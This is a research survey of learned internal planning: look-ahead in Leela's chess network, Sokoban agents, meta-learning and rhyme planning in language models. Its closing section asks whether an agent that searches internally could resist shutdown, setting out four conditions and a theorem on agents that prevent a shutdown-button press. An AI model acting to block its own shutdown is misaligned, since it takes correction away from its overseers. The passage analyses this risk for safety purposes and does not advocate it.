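Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P(a) is the policy head's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the total visits to all moves in the position, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

For example, suppose that c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. The policy head gave a quiet move a probability of 0.6 and a knight sacrifice 0.05. The quiet move has had 80 visits and an average value of 0.1, and the sacrifice has had 4 visits and an average value of 0.5. The quiet move scores 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25 and the sacrifice scores 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the search tries the sacrifice next. If the sacrifice's average value stays high, it ends up with most of the visits despite the low probability from the policy head.

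Training feeds this result back into the network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes the procedure. Leela plays games against itself, using the search to choose moves. For each position, the policy head learns to reproduce each move's share of the visits, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game. If the sacrifice received 850 of 1,000 visits, the policy head's target for that move is 0.85. The network in these studies learned from searches that an earlier Leela network had guided.

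The policy head's target comes from a search that plans with the rules of chess, so this training is not model-free. But the finished network can play without the search, by running once through its 15 layers and playing the move with the highest probability. A slightly smaller Leela network playing this way reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players. Sandmann and colleagues also entered the network they studied there, and it got ratings between 2099 and 2306, though it played only against other bots and chose its first five moves partly at random.

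The training target includes a rating for each move, but not the replies that the search considered or the line that made a sacrifice work. A network could match the target by looking ahead, or by learning a huge number of rules of thumb about the present board, such as "a knight that attacks two pieces at once is usually well placed".

### Following a knight sacrifice through the network

Jenner and colleagues used chess puzzles to tell these possibilities apart. In their main example, White moves a knight to g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. They count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. A rule that only counted pieces would reject the first move, because it gives up a knight.

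The study started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a best line of at least three moves. To remove easy puzzles, it used a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters, compared with about 109 million in the strong network being studied. It dropped any puzzle in which the weak network gave one of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. It kept the rest only if the strong network gave each of those moves at least 50% and the weak network gave the opponent's reply a fairly high probability. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

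The results therefore describe hard tactical positions that Leela solves, not its ordinary play. The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there.

Leela's network is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word, so every layer holds separate activations for each square. This lets researchers patch one square at a time, but they also need a suitable second board. For each position, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and chose one that made the strong network stop choosing the correct move while barely changing the weak network's output. Such a change ruins the combination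 without making the first move look obviously worse.

The researchers then patched activations from the changed board into Leela's run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. In the example, the boards differ at h6. Patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, patching h4 in the middle layers and patching g6 in the late layers. So the information about the change passed through h4, where the rook would land later, before it reached g6, where the knight had to land now.

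The same pattern appeared across the puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured each effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the correct move's probability to the total probability of all other moves. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they patched the most influential square in each puzzle other than the changed square and the targets of the first and third moves. This lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. The comparison is demanding because it uses the largest effect among 61 squares.

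### Attention between present and future squares

In a transformer, *attention heads* carry information from one position to another. In Leela, each head computes 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which determine how much information one square receives from the other. When the researchers patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest effect.

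In 29.8% of puzzles, this head's largest weight was the one carrying information from the third move's target square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example). Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. This change had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

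The head seems to do this mainly when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. In the puzzles where the reply landed on a different square, removing the other 4,095 weights had the larger effect. The researchers also couldn't explain why patching the square of the opponent's reply had so little effect.

Other heads connect squares according to how the pieces move. The researchers identified 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do after a future move. To test this, they took the heads for the piece making the third move and blocked the information leaving that move's target square. In a case like the example, they would block information from h4 to every square except d4 in the rook heads, so that the network could still represent the rook's move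 but not what the rook could do from h4.

This test used only puzzles with lines longer than three moves, so there were still consequences to work out after the third move. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is the best evidence in the paper that Leela uses the consequences of a future move, because the network depends on what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet.

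Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It uses the target square t₁ of the first move to predict the target square t₃ of the third:

Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c).

Here h_y is the list of activations for square y, U and V are learned matrices, and c is a learned constant. The softmax turns the scores of all 64 squares into probabilities. The formula has the same form as the one for attention weights because the researchers got the idea from L12H12. A second probe then uses the predicted target to find the square the piece comes from.

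On puzzles held back from training, the probe's accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues present this as the accuracy for predicting the move, though their published curve is for the move's target square. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. But a random network is a weak comparison, because it has learned nothing about chess. The trained network may represent facts such as which squares are undefended, and a probe could combine these to predict the third move fairly well. The patching and attention results make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation.

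The experiments show look-ahead, as in Sokoban, but they do not show search. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares that line with alternatives. They do not explain the network's algorithm in detail, and they note that chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do.

### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied these methods to longer lines and to positions with two promising options. He concluded that Leela processes information up to the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth move.

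The evidence that Leela looks ahead is weaker for moves further in the future. Patching the target square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. For the seventh move, patching had only a small effect, and a probe did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. These methods can therefore detect look-ahead to about seven moves at most, and the results don't show that Leela plans reliably that far ahead.

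Leela's representations also depend heavily on the position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In three-move puzzles, the third move's square mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when the third move landed on the square of the opponent's reply. The fifth move's square showed the same pattern, and the seventh's showed it partly. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, mattered more in other lines.

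Cruz suggests that the network applies similar mechanisms at different distances, as one would expect of a general look-ahead procedure. However, one type of five-move puzzle did not fit the proposed pattern. A large store of specialised patterns for captures and checkmates would also depend on the type of position. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

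He also tested whether Leela considers more than one line. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles met his conditions. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and then give at least 70% to one reply and to one third move in each line. The best line could not end in checkmate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares.

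If the two lines are A and B, patching the square of B's first move made Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, because that square directly affects B's probability. But patching the square of B's *third* move often had the same effect. Leela therefore seems to represent a continuation it might not play, and that continuation influences its choice.

This does not show that the network has a separate step for comparing the lines, because the probabilities of all moves must add up to 1, so anything that makes B less likely makes the other moves more likely. L12H12 also appeared to carry information from the third move to the first within each line, but not between lines. Leela may therefore score the two lines separately and compare them only when it turns the scores into probabilities.

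That could still count as a shallow form of learned internal search if each score reflected the position its line leads to. Cruz's experiments don't establish this, because a familiar tactical pattern in line B could raise B's score without Leela evaluating the resulting position. The results are also fairly weak. The four types of puzzle for which he shows patching results have 36 to 111 examples each, and in at least half of the puzzles Leela clearly preferred one of the two moves.

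### Solutions that the final layer rejects

Leela may look ahead correctly and still play a different move. Sandmann and colleagues found this by using the *logit lens* to read off which move the network would choose after each layer. This technique sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result to the policy head. In a tournament between these partial networks, Elo ratings rose from 351 at the input to 1,670 at the penultimate layer and 2,268 for the full network.

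Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if an earlier layer chose the correct move but the full network did not. Selecting puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the full network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network also gave the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been played, so the network could finish these combinations even though it did not choose the first move.

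In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution the network rejects involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of the puzzles, and about half of these are mates in two.

Because moves were read after so many layers, some might have been correct by chance. To check whether look-ahead had contributed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and probes located the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles.

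They also removed the L12H12 weight that connects the third move to the first, testing this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the penultimate layer. After the removal, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other weights were removed instead. Also removing the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%. These are lower bounds on the effect of look-ahead, because the information might also travel by other routes. Look-ahead therefore helped to produce the earlier solution in many of these puzzles, but in the rest the network may have found it by simpler means.

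Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network rejects these solutions because it has learned to prefer safe play, which works well in ordinary games but fails when a sacrifice wins. They scored each possible move with hand-written measures from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as the safety of the player's own king and the threats from the opponent. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that made the player safer, and they put less weight on creating threats.

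To test whether this preference causes the rejections, they added a direction to the network's activations that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. They chose its strength on half of a general set of 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the other half. At the penultimate layer, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, clearly more than random directions did. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which had played no part in choosing the setting.

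These figures alone do not prove that the change undid a specific rejection. With the change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Sacrifices work much more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so making Leela more aggressive should help in many puzzles anyway.

Another result supports the researchers' explanation. A similar change near the start of the network recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared only in the final layer. The earlier layers' assessments stayed much the same, so the change seems to have mainly weakened the final layer's rejection. The researchers do not explain how the network implements the preference. They also tested its causes in only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in several others.

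In the forgotten puzzles, the full network's value head gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6% before the correct move and 75.6% after it. An external search can find the sacrifice because the estimate rises so much once the move is on the board. Given the low estimate beforehand, it would be too strong to claim that the network rates its position as winning and then plays safe.

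These mistakes would not have matched the training target either. When the researchers ran the original self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. They also ran Leela's normal playing search with different limits on its size, once using the final layer's probabilities and once using the penultimate layer's. The table shows how often Leela played the correct first move.

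| Search limit, in nodes | Forgotten, final layer | Forgotten, penultimate layer | Solved, final layer | Solved, penultimate layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

The first row partly reflects how the researchers selected the puzzles, since by definition the full network failed every forgotten puzzle and solved every solved one. But the final layer also makes the network much stronger in whole games, so its preferences are useful on average. In positions like the forgotten puzzles, which probably never occurred in training, the same preferences prevent Leela from playing a move that its look-ahead supports, so someone who had found only the look-ahead mechanism would predict the wrong move.

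### Imitating search and learning from reward

In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations of chess positions. Like Leela, it learned from the output of a search and played very well without an external one. They first called their paper *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. The later title, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, better conveys where the skill came from, since Stockfish did the searching beforehand and training compressed the results into the network's weights.

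A comparison on the Leela project's blog found that this network and the version of Leela studied here solved puzzles about equally well. Jenner and colleagues suggest that, because the two are similar in design and strength, this network may also have learned to look ahead or search internally. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues examined only Leela networks, so none of them tested this.

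The Leela results do extend the Sokoban evidence in one respect. Leela's training target scored only the moves available in the current position, yet the network learned to represent later moves without being shown a plan or rewarded for storing one. It also represents them in a single pass through a transformer, whereas the Sokoban network can develop its plan over several steps.

But imitating a search gives a network far more help than reward does. Suppose an agent plays a winning sacrifice 5% of the time and finds the necessary follow-up 10% of the time. If it learned only from the results of its own games, it would complete the combination in one of every 200 games that reached this position. When it played the sacrifice but missed the follow-up, it might learn that the sacrifice loses a piece. A search can explore the follow-up before the agent ever plays it, and immediately give the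 sacrifice a high training target. Leela therefore doesn't show that reward alone would have led a chess network to look ahead, and the Sokoban agent is better evidence on that point.

Leela also can't be used to test the no-gradient argument about shutdown, because a chess player, like the Sokoban agent, can end a run sooner by winning. Leela's training even directly favored shorter wins, because the search that produced its training data used a prediction of how many moves were left to give them a small bonus.

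## Where else does internal planning appear, and when should it be expected?

The best evidence that reward alone can produce a planner comes from one network design, the DRC, playing one game, Sokoban. The DRC suits Sokoban unusually well, because it passes information mainly between neighbouring squares and a push affects only neighbouring squares. Planning might therefore depend on that fit. Researchers have also looked for planning in other Sokoban networks, in another game and in language models, but often without the full set of probes and edits used on the DRC.

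### Other networks that play Sokoban

Besides DRC(3,3), Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once before each move, and a DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times. They trained both for 100 million steps, less than half as long as the main agent. Taufeeque and colleagues examined the much smaller DRC(1,1), and both groups trained a *ResNet*, which passes the board through a stack of layers once, outputs a move, and keeps no memory for the next step.

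| Network | Can probes read future moves? | Do edits redirect the agent? | Does thinking time help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(9,1), Bush | Yes, in the later layers | Yes, with stronger edits | Yes, 5.3% more medium levels |
| DRC(1,9), Bush | Yes | Yes, less reliably for boxes | Barely, 0.8% more medium levels |
| DRC(1,1), Taufeeque | Mainly moves in the near future | Not reported | Yes |
| ResNet, Bush | Yes | Yes, best in the first block | Not possible |
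| ResNet, Taufeeque | Yes, from all layers together | Not reported | Not possible |

DRC(9,1) is close to an ordinary recurrent network because it has no extra ticks between moves. It solved 94.2% of new levels, while DRC(1,9) solved only 84.9%. DRC(9,1)'s plan also became more accurate over five thinking steps, so extra ticks are not necessary for planning, though it needed more moves than the other networks to form a plan.

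In DRC(9,1), probes read the boxes' directions well in layers 6 to 8, and slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6. But edits to a box's route worked much better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suspect that several layers hold the plan for the boxes but only layer 6 changes it. If so, a researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy alone would have edited one that holds the plan but doesn't change it.

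The smallest network, DRC(1,1), has a more limited plan than DRC(3,3). Its probe for box directions had an F1 score of 72.3 and was worse at predicting distant moves. Thinking steps made the plan longer and more accurate but, unlike with DRC(3,3), did not help the network with levels that need longer solutions.

The ResNets are a harder test because any plan has to form within a single pass. Bush and colleagues used one with 24 blocks of layers. Their probes for box directions improved up to about the tenth block and then got worse, while those for the agent's own directions kept improving until about the sixteenth. One would expect this order if the network computed the boxes' routes before the agent's. The arrows formed a working plan by the tenth block in two of the four levels that the researchers illustrate.

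Edits to this ResNet worked very well in the first block, even though probes were more accurate in later ones. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms a plan early, when it is easiest to change, and then refines it. A simpler explanation is that an edit in the first block is almost a change to the board itself, so the network may have responded as it would to a new wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues probed a ResNet with nine blocks. A probe that read all its layers together had an F1 score of 84.5, almost as high as the 86.4 for DRC(3,3), although the DRC was scored on harder levels. But the ResNet solved only 59.4% of medium levels, while the DRC solved 76.6%. A network can evidently represent where it will push the boxes without choosing good pushes. The paper's introduction describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but the experiments it reports on this network use only probes, which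 can't show that the ResNet acts on what it represents.

### A different game

In Mini PacMan, the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Eating one of the maze's four pills lets the agent eat ghosts for the next 20 steps. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on random 13 by 13 mazes and found little sign in the network of agent approach direction, the concept that had worked in Sokoban.

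After trying other concepts, the researchers found that probes could predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They could not tell whether the network also stores the direction of each step at those squares. In their examples, the predicted squares usually formed connected paths, which often led to a pill or an edible ghost. The network seemed to change large parts of its plan more readily than in Sokoban.

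The researchers describe these results as very preliminary. They did not edit the network, so the results don't show that the agent follows the paths. They also chose the 16-step concept only after their original one failed, which makes it weaker evidence than a concept chosen in advance.

The original failure is not strong evidence against planning either. Agent approach direction covers the agent's route until the end of the episode. In Sokoban the agent can settle its whole route early, but in Mini PacMan the ghosts' movements would soon make such a route useless, so a planner would do better to look a short way ahead and keep revising. Bush and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

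### Networks that learn within an episode

A different line of research trained recurrent networks on many related tasks instead of a single game. Jane Wang and colleagues introduced the approach, called *meta-reinforcement learning*, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They used an actor-critic method and gave the network its previous action and reward as inputs. After training they froze the weights, but the network improved within each new episode because its memory recorded which actions had led to reward. A slow algorithm adjusts the weights over many episodes, and the trained network then carries out a faster learning procedure of its own.

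The slow algorithm is model-free, but the fast procedure need not be. Wang and colleagues tested whether it was using the *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues developed in 2011 to study human choices. Suppose action A leads to room 1 in 80% of trials and to room 2 in the rest, while action B does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these reward rates occasionally swap. The player chooses A, lands in room 2, which was the less likely outcome, and gets a reward. A player who simply repeats rewarded actions chooses A again, but one who knows where each action usually leads chooses B, because it is more likely to lead back to room 2.

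| What happened after choosing A | Repeat what was rewarded | Use the transition probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, reward | A | A |
| Usual room, no reward | B | B |
| Unusual room, reward | A | B |
| Unusual room, no reward | B | A |

If both rooms were equally likely to be the good one beforehand, a reward in room 2 raises the probability that it is the good one to 90%. The expected reward is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in room 2 and 0.18 in room 1. Choosing B therefore gives an average reward of 0.69, and choosing A gives 0.31.

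Although the network was trained with a model-free method, its choices followed the pattern expected of an agent that uses a model. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang et al., 2018) reported this result again and proposed that the brain may work in a similar way, with dopamine slowly training a prefrontal network that then learns quickly by itself.

However, an agent can produce the pattern in the table's last column without looking ahead. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan pointed out in 2015 that it can infer which room is currently good and keep a fixed habit for each case, such as choosing B when room 2 seems good. As long as A and B always lead to the same rooms with the same probabilities, model-free training can reinforce that habit, and the agent never has to predict where B leads. The devaluation test has the same weakness.

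The task shows that model-free training can produce a network that adapts its choices to the structure of a problem. To show that the network plans, researchers would also have to find its representation of the room it predicts it will reach, change that representation before the network chooses, and see whether the choice changes. The Sokoban experiments include tests of this kind.

### Language models

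A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can plan in two places. Within a *forward pass*, the computation that produces one token, its activations may represent words it will write much later. It can also write its plan in a *chain of thought*, intermediate steps that it reads back as part of its input.

The best-known evidence for the first kind comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. In their main example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model's second line ends with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added features for "green" instead,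 it wrote a line that led up to "green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it".

These edits provide good evidence of look-ahead because they show that the planned word affects the words before it. The model also represented two possible endings at once, as the Sokoban network does with two routes. But the experiments did not show it composing a line for each ending and comparing the two lines. It may have chosen the rhyme by association and then written a line to fit it.

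Later work suggests that this kind of planning depends on the model and the task. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) applied causal tests to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B. Gemma improvised when completing the same kind of poem, without choosing the rhyme in advance. When writing code, it planned in some cases and improvised in very similar ones.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a word as planned only if the plan both caused the model to write that word later and shaped the text before it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". The larger models were better at this. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger ones seldom planned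 far ahead.

Finding a future word in a model's activations also may not show that the model planned ahead. Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine distinguished two explanations in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024). In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is useless for the present token because it will help with a later one. In *breadcrumbs*, the computation that helps most with the present token also happens to help later. They trained models without any reward for pre-caching and measured how much worse the models performed. They found clear pre-caching in an artificial task. In ordinary text, the results fitted breadcrumbs better, though pre-caching increased with model size.

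These language models first learned by predicting human text, so they don't show what reward alone can produce. Poets often choose a rhyme before they write the line, so predicting their text well may require a model to represent the rhyme early. Similarly, learning to match a search's choices may have led Leela to represent later chess moves.

Planning in a chain of thought has a more direct connection to reward. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, writes passages in which it notices a mistake and corrects it. Bush and colleagues see a similarity to the way the DRC revises its plans. But a chain of thought can contain several attempted solutions and an assessment of each even if no single forward pass looks far ahead. The search then takes place in the text, which serves as memory. A chain of thought is therefore not evidence of learned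 internal search in the sense used for the Sokoban network, where the alternatives exist only in the activations. People can read the text, although it may not match the computation that determines the model's answer.

### When reward favours thinking

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) explains why model-free training would reinforce thinking, which earns no reward by itself, in agents that choose when to think. The paper adds a *thought state* to the ordinary description of an environment. At each step, the agent takes either an ordinary action, which can change the world and earn reward, or a thought action, which changes only its thought state. The policy depends on both the environment state and the thought state, so a thought action can change what the agent does next.

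They assume that rewards are never negative. Without this assumption, an agent might keep thinking just to put off a penalty. They also assume that a thought action always has the same result in the same situation, and that the agent can reach some positive reward from every situation.

Their example has ten positions in a row, with a goal at one end, and two thought states. Under its initial policy, the agent walks away from the goal in state 0 and towards it in state 1. Suppose the goal pays 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent is three steps away in state 0. If it keeps walking away, it earns nothing. If it switches to state 1 first, it reaches the goal one step late and earns 0.9³, or about 0.73.

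Walking straight to the goal would give an even higher return of 0.81, but the first update can't find this policy. It evaluates a step towards the goal by assuming that the agent then follows its old policy, which in state 0 would turn it round again. So the update selects the thought action. Later updates correct the policy in state 0, starting next to the goal and working backwards. After ten updates, the agent walks straight to the goal from every position without taking the thought action.

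This illustrates a general theorem. A thought action is worth γv(s, τ′), where s is the state of the world, τ′ the new thought state and v the expected return under the current policy. If an update replaces an ordinary action with a thought action, then

v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ),

where τ is the old thought state. The agent's existing policy must already do better after the thought than before it. Initialisation matters for this reason. If the policy behaves equally badly in every thought state, thinking only delays reward, and training has no reason to select it. Hanna and Corrado report that open-source language models meet the condition, since they often answer better after writing out some reasoning.

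Hanna and Corrado's theory applies less directly to the DRC. As they say, their theory treats thinking as an action that the policy selects, whereas the planning that Bush and colleagues found is computation inside the policy. The DRC runs its ticks at every step whether they help or not, so it only has to learn how to use them, not whether to run them.

The agent's pacing comes closer to a thought action, because walking in a circle leaves the board unchanged and gives the network time to revise its memory. On this view, training could reinforce pacing only once the network already acted better after extra computation. But Hanna and Corrado also prove that an optimal policy never takes thought actions, and the Sokoban agent was still pacing after two billion steps. The proof compares all possible policies, including one that picks the right move in every position without delay. A network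 of limited size may not be able to represent that policy, so it can still benefit from thinking.

### Does competence require a model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works. The proof does not consider how the agent was trained.

The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of them, the rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent is given goals made up of one or more steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal with up to n steps, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy succeeds 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

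Suppose a robot's attempt to open a door succeeds 70% of the time, and we want to learn this number from the robot's choices alone. We give it a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It can commit to the door opening at most k times in 100 attempts, or to the door opening more than k times. Its first action shows which it has chosen. When k is small, a competent robot chooses "more than k", and when k is large, it chooses "at most k". It switches somewhere near 70, which reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues show that the error in estimating a true probability P is at most

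√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the true probability. Longer goals make it more accurate. No such guarantee holds for agents that are competent only at one-step goals, because they can act optimally without their choices revealing the probabilities.

The result supports the idea that a broadly competent agent has predictive knowledge, even if nobody gave it a model. But it concerns what an observer can work out from the agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. An agent that only looked up the right action for every goal and state in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could reconstruct the environment's probabilities from its choices. To search, the agent itself would have to use such information to generate and compare plans.

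The theorem also doesn't cover the agents in the planning experiments. A Sokoban agent pursues one goal, and it can't free a trapped box, which breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other. The kernels that Taufeeque's group found in the network are therefore separate evidence of a partial model.

### Recurrence, computation and varied tasks

Quick reactions work badly in Sokoban, and the DRC has the time and memory to do better. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) study how much extra computation matters in general. They treat a policy as a program with a time limit and prove that, for some tasks, policies with more time do arbitrarily better than any policy with substantially less. They also prove that a policy with too little time can match the best policy on every training task and still fail on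 infinitely many longer ones. Such a policy has learned rules that happen to work on short tasks, while a correct general procedure would need more steps than the time limit allows.

Both theorems show only that such tasks exist. To see whether extra computation helps in practice, Ghugare and colleagues built a simple recurrent network and tested it on 31 tasks. The network applies the same block of weights several times before each action. More repetitions usually improved performance, though on puzzles and grid tasks the benefit often peaked at five. In simulated robotics, the gains were considerable on manipulation tasks that needed long sequences of actions and small on navigation.

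They also trained agents on short tasks and tested them on longer ones. The recurrent network learned faster than networks without repetition on all five tasks and finished ahead on four. On one version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which each switch also flips its neighbours, it was the only design whose performance was much better than trivial. It also outperformed residual networks with up to five times as many parameters, so parameter count alone doesn't explain its advantage.

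We would expect these results if the network used its extra steps to plan, but other computations could produce them too. For example, extra steps also help a network combine information from distant parts of its input. The Sokoban ResNets show that a network can represent future moves without recurrence, since a deep enough stack of layers can build them up in one pass. But recurrence lets a network reuse the same procedure for longer problems and continue a plan from one move to the next.

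More computation doesn't always help. Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a policy to decide after each internal step whether to act or continue, up to eight steps. The policy learned both decisions from reward, with a small penalty for long computation. Across twelve tasks it used 3.3 steps on average. It scored higher than the best fixed-step policy on seven tasks, equalled it on one and scored lower on four. On two of those four, a policy that always used a single step did best.

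Its gains were mostly small, and only three of the seven were statistically significant. The method also included extra training in predicting reward, which accounted for most of its gain on one task. Still, it makes sense for computation to help in some states and not others. If 10% of states need eight steps and the rest need one, a policy that can tell them apart needs only 1.7 steps on average. Any fixed number of steps would be too many for the easy states or too few for the hard ones.

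The sources disagree about how much training on varied tasks matters. Hanna and Corrado suggest that training on many tasks first can give an agent the different behaviours that make thinking worthwhile. In a toy domain, agents that combined such training with thought actions learned from less data than agents that could not think. Ghugare and colleagues reply that the value of computation depends neither on earlier training nor on having many tasks, and they trained their networks from scratch.

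The two claims are compatible because Hanna and Corrado explain when an agent will choose to delay an action, while Ghugare and colleagues show that a policy can benefit from computation that its designers build into every decision. Salla and Stepputtis's policy is an intermediate case. It learned when to stop without first mastering many tasks, but its designers gave it a separate action output at each depth and had it stop at random depths during training so that each output could become useful.

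Variety within a task may matter more than the number of tasks. Ghugare and colleagues' networks often started each episode with a new position and goal, much as the Sokoban agents were given new levels. A network can memorise what to do in a few situations, but with 900,000 levels it gains more from a procedure that works on all of them. Nobody has tested this effect by varying only the number of situations and comparing the plans that form inside the networks.

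*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) also links task variety to an advantage for learned search, but in an agent that starts with an explicit, already trained model. The agent learns how to score the outcomes that the model predicts and how to improve its plans. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a flexible enough learned procedure can outperform any fixed search method when different tasks call for different kinds of search. Sommer and Schilling stress that this result concerns what a network can represent, not what training will find. A policy trained without a model has a harder problem, because it must learn both the predictions and the procedure that uses them from reward alone.

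## Does the no-gradient argument survive if the policy searches internally?

An agent that learned to plan from reward alone would not necessarily resist shutdown. For its internal search to produce resistance that training never rewarded, four conditions have to hold:

1. The search considers actions that influence shutdown.
2. The agent's model predicts how those actions affect the length of the run.
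3. The evaluator scores longer runs higher.
4. The result of the search controls the agent's action.

If one of these fails, the agent might still block shutdown by accident, but its search would not be the cause.

The conditions resemble the assumptions of a theorem by Thornley about agents that can affect whether someone presses their shutdown button. In Thorstad's account, the theorem assumes that the agent predicts what it would do next after each available action, and uses those predictions to work out what the action leads to. It also assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only what follows. Given these assumptions and four more about its preferences, an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects when nobody presses the button to what it expects when someone does. The theorem describes an idealised agent, and a trained network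 may lack some of that agent's features.

### The four conditions in Sokoban and chess

| Condition | Sokoban network | Leela's chess network |
|---|---|---|
| Search considers actions that influence shutdown | Untested. It plans the push that ends a level, but no action affected shutdown | Untested. It looks ahead to checkmates, which end the game, but no move affects shutdown |
| Model predicts their effect on length | Untested. Its partial model moves boxes between squares, and its critic may count the steps left | Untested. The search that trained it estimated how many moves were left, but the look-ahead experiments did not test for this |
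| Evaluator scores longer runs higher | Untested for runs. Between routes, length does not seem to decide | Untested. Training slightly favoured shorter wins |
| Search controls the action | Supported, most clearly for box moves | Partly supported. The final layer sometimes rejects a move that look-ahead supports |

Only the last condition has direct support. Taufeeque and colleagues could change the agent's next move in 88.1% of cases by editing the Sokoban network's box and agent channels together.

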